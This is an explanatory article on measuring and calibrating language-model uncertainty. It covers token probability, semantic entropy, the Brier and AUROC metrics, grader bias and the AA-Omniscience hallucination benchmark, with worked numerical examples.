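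The best measure also depends on the model. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* tested how well several measures tracked the share of true statements in biographies. Average token probability had a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement with other sampled biographies had correlations of 0.56 to 0.73 across the four models. A developer who validated token probability on GPT-4o and then used it on either Gemini model would get almost no information from it.

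Reasoning before answering can also make token probability uninformative. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models reasoned and then gave a one-token decision, such as a multiple-choice letter or a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Across 64 samples per question, 94.6% to 99.9% of decision tokens had a probability above 0.99, depending on the model and dataset. Yet the models answered only 67–82% of test questions from the same datasets correctly.

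To find the cause, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92–100% of cases, again giving it a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore measures how clearly the preceding text points to a decision, not how likely that decision is to be right.

The model's uncertainty can still show up in which line of reasoning it happens to write. If *r* is a line of reasoning, the overall probability of an answer is

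$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r)$$

If 60% of the model's lines of reasoning end in "safe" and 40% in "unsafe", the overall probability of "safe" is about 60%. The decision token in each sample still has a probability of nearly 100%, so the 60% can be estimated from repeated samples but not from a single token's probability.

GRPO with a binary reward didn't solve the problem because the models produced almost no moderately confident samples for it to reinforce. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore trained the decision token separately. They trained it towards a probability of 100% for the chosen option when the decision was right, and towards equal probabilities for all options when it was wrong. This lowered the ECE in all 12 comparisons with ordinary GRPO, and accuracy stayed within three percentage points of ordinary GRPO's. Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning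 had an even lower ECE in nine of the 12, but it was generally less accurate.

These targets don't form a proper scoring rule. If a decision has probability *p* of being right and there are *K* options, its average target is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*K*. With two options, a model that is right 60% of the time should learn a confidence of 80%, so the method would leave it overconfident even if training worked perfectly.

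### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. The table compares three ways it could assign confidence to its answers.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 95% on 60 answers (57 right), 7.5% on 40 (3 right) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.056 |
| 99% on the same 60 answers, 98% on the same 40 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

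A reader who accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence would accept none under the first assignment, 60 under the second (57 of them right), and all 100 under the third, including the 40 errors. ECE does not distinguish the first two assignments, and AUROC does not distinguish the last two.

The Brier score distinguishes all three because it combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a share $w_k$ of the answers have confidence $q_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and the overall accuracy is *a*, then

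$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k(q_k-a_k)^2 + a(1-a) - \sum_k w_k(a_k-a)^2$$

The first sum is the miscalibration. The last sum, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. The second assignment has no miscalibration and a resolution of 0.184, so its score is 0.24 − 0.184 = 0.056.

Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor resolution. With the third assignment, a developer could use questions with known answers to learn that a stated confidence of 99% means 95% and one of 98% means 7.5%. No such correction can help when every answer has the same confidence. A correction also has to work on new kinds of questions, and RLCR's calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tasks.

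ECE can improve because a model makes fewer mistakes, without any real change in its confidence. GRPO lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.30 to 0.24, while accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%. These figures imply an average confidence of about 97–98% both before and after training.

### Errors from small samples

If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss that answer about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but about 35% of the time ten samples will all agree and the estimated entropy will be zero.

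On average the estimate is too low, because small samples leave out rare answers. For a model that is equally likely to give any of ten answers, the true entropy is 3.32 bits, but the average estimate from ten samples is only about 2.55.

These errors also affect rewards. FiSCoRe treats an answer as certain if at least five of ten samples share its meaning. An answer that the model gives 40% of the time appears at least five times in about 37% of ten-sample groups, so the same answer can earn a reward for "sure" in one training step and for "unsure" in the next.

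Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the problem with a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy. They start with a prior over how the model might divide its probability between meanings and update it with each sample. In a simple version with two possible answers, where every division is equally likely at the start, ten identical samples leave an expected entropy of 0.36 bits instead of zero.

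In that simple version, a single sample gives no information about the entropy, because there is no other answer to compare it with. The full method also uses the probability the model gave to the sampled text. If that text had a probability of 0.8, all the other meanings together can have at most 0.2, so even one sample is informative. The method keeps sampling only while its estimate is uncertain. It reached the same AUROC as the original method with 53% as many samples.

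In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided repeated sampling on new questions. They computed semantic entropy for a set of training questions and labelled each one as high or low. They trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the model's activations while it processed a single answer. Measuring semantic entropy directly takes five to ten times as much computation as writing one answer, while the probe adds almost none.

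Training the probe doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because its labels come from semantic entropy. On datasets it wasn't trained on, it detected hallucinations better than probes trained on whether answers were right. But when the model always repeats an error, semantic entropy is low, so the label indicates low uncertainty.

For the long answers in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification*, using more than five samples barely improved performance. Random sampling error keeps shrinking beyond that point, so most of the remaining mistakes must have another cause.

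### Not knowing and having several good answers

When asked to name a city in the United Kingdom, a model might say "London" half the time and "Leeds" half the time. Both answers are correct, but the semantic entropy is 1 bit, the same as if the model gave two different birthdays for one person equally often. A reward based on that entropy could train the model to say "I don't know" in response to a question it can answer easily.

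Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge and aleatoric when it comes from a question having more than one good answer. If a model is asked for a person's birthday and doesn't know it, learning the date would remove the uncertainty. If it is asked to name a British city, many answers are good, and learning about more cities would only add to them.

Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) propose a way to separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to a question having several right answers in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. They ask a model the same question again, with an earlier answer included in the prompt as a possible answer. If the model has learned the right answers, its probabilities should change little. Otherwise, it may use the earlier answer as evidence and repeat it.

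In one example, the model remains confident that London is the capital of the United Kingdom even when the prompt repeatedly suggests Paris. But when asked about Ireland's national instrument, it becomes much less likely to give the correct answer, the harp, if the prompt repeatedly suggests the uilleann pipes.

They measure this effect with the mutual information between successive answers. The following table gives hypothetical probabilities for pairs of answers.

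| Pair of answers | Cities: A is London, B is Leeds | Birthdays: A is 3 July, B is 15 June |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B, then A | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B, then B | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

Each answer considered alone has an entropy of 1 bit in both columns. Only the birthday answers influence each other.

The method has a mathematical justification. Let *Q* be the model's distribution over pairs of answers, with $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ for the separate answers, and let *P* be the true distribution of answers. If true answers are independent of each other, then

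$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P \times P) = I_Q + D_{\text{KL}}(Q_1 \,\|\, P) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q_2 \,\|\, P)$$

where $I_Q$ is the mutual information. The other two terms can't be negative, so the model's total divergence from the truth is at least $I_Q$. High mutual information therefore proves that the model's distribution is wrong. Low mutual information proves nothing, because a model that always gives the same false date has zero mutual information and a large divergence.

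In experiments, the method did about as well as semantic entropy when nearly every question had one right answer, and better when questions with many right answers were mixed in. The method can fail because a prompt can influence a model for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. A model that tends to defer to whatever the user suggests might abandon an answer even when it has little uncertainty about it, and the method would then overestimate that uncertainty.

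Questions with several correct answers also make it harder to check the claims in a long answer. In one approach, a developer turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and checks whether the replies agree. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, an obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" But she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so a model could give different replies that are all true. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids that problem but reveals the answer. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* found that this approach worked poorly on single claims, and suggests the difficulty of choosing a question as a reason.

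### Errors in matching and grading

Semantic entropy depends on a classifier that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time, which is close to what Kuhn and colleagues found, and its errors are independent. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the method compares each of the last nine with the existing group. The chance that all nine decisions are correct is 63%. One mistake that splits off a single answer raises the estimated entropy from 0 to 0.47 bits.

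Researchers also need to know which answers are right to compute AUROC, and their graders make mistakes. Suppose half the answers are right and a grader mislabels 10% of each kind at random. If *A* is the true AUROC, the measured value is 0.8*A* + 0.1. A perfect measure would score 0.90, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 would score 0.70. Random mistakes of this kind make every measure look worse but don't change how the measures rank.

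Systematic grading mistakes can change the order. A common way to grade short answers is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words aren't in the reference. A grader with a cut-off of 0.3 would mark this correct answer wrong.

The longer answer also has a lower probability. If every word is one token with a probability of 0.9, the short answer has a probability of 0.9 and the long one 0.53. Token probability would then appear to have detected an error in the long answer, when in fact the grader had marked a correct answer wrong. A confidence measure that doesn't depend on length would not look more accurate because of the grader's mistake.

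Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC rankings become distorted when a confidence measure and a grader share a bias. They confirmed this with seven grading methods and eight uncertainty measures. Language models acting as graders were the least biased by length. This favours them over word overlap, although their mistakes may still matter if the grader and the answering model are from the same family.

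### Comparing measures on long answers

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* tested five models on 500 biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each question, the researchers generated one main answer and ten more for comparison. They split the main answer into claims or sentences and scored each part with several methods.

The simplest method for claims estimates the probability that each comparison answer entails the claim, and averages the ten results. If eight of the ten answers clearly support a birthplace, the claim gets about 0.8. A more complex method collects the claims from all the answers, builds a network linking each claim to the answers that support it, and gives higher scores to more central claims. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models, using the best version of each method.

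| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, support from other answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claims, position in the network | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claims, agreement on a question about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentences, support from other answers | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

The network never beat the simple method by as much as 0.01, so the extra effort of using it seems hard to justify. Asking the model to state its confidence in each claim did worse than both but better than asking questions about the claims. All the methods did worse on science and geography than on biographies, so tuning a reward on biographies alone is risky.

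A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.79 can help a developer decide which claims to remove. Keeping only the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims with the highest scores raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. But out of every 100 claims, this removed about 27 of the 72 true ones along with 23 of the 28 false ones.

The scores were less reliable as probabilities than as rankings. Few methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1, and three of the network measures had ECEs above 0.6. When a reward penalizes false claims, whether a claim is worth making depends on the probability that it is true, so a good ranking isn't enough. A developer would first have to recalibrate the scores on claims with known labels.

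Scoring a whole answer requires combining the scores of its claims, and averaging them worked best overall. Using only the lowest score reduced the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, so one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the rest of the answer.

The labels in this comparison aren't perfect either. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia articles, and it was also one of the five models tested. Small differences between methods or models may therefore reflect the grader.

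### What current models do when they don't know

If a benchmark records only whether a model answers or declines, its designers don't have to choose between measures of confidence. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, takes this approach with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering.

The company's net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining to answer. It runs from −100 to 100. This is the reward with a penalty of *L* = 1, which sets a confidence threshold of 50% for answering.

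The company also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is the share of a model's failures that are false answers, not the share of all its answers that are false. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and the other one incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%.

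Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The table shows how its scores change as it declines to answer more of those 40.

| Uncertain questions declined | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| Half | 65 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 43% |
| All | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0% |

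In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5 on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These figures imply that wrong answers increased from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The newer model therefore gained about as many wrong answers as right ones, and its net score didn't change. The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate makes the difference look much larger.

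Version 1.1 of the benchmark, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models now score lower, so its results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, which implies that it gets about 12% of questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. When the original benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

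Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When they don't answer correctly, they almost always decline or give a partial answer, so they get at most about 4% of all questions wrong. Since their net scores are below Fable 5.2's, they must answer fewer questions correctly than it does. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

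The better behaviour depends on the penalty for an error. If the penalty were 9 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's current answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and it would do better by declining every question. It could presumably beat both scores by declining only the questions it is least certain about, but these figures don't show how well it can identify them.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the company's overall index, a prominent ranking of models, and gives 100% minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. A model can therefore gain by declining a question, which was impossible on most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed.

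But combining the two numbers this way can lower a model's score when it gives more right answers and no more wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 79% of questions right, gets 12% wrong and declines 9%, roughly like Fable 5.2. If it then learns the answers to some of the questions it used to decline, equal to 1% of the total, its accuracy rises to 80%. Its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 60%, because the same number of wrong answers is now a larger share of the questions it gets wrong or declines. The higher accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index and the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.14, so the index falls. The same change would raise the net score by one point.
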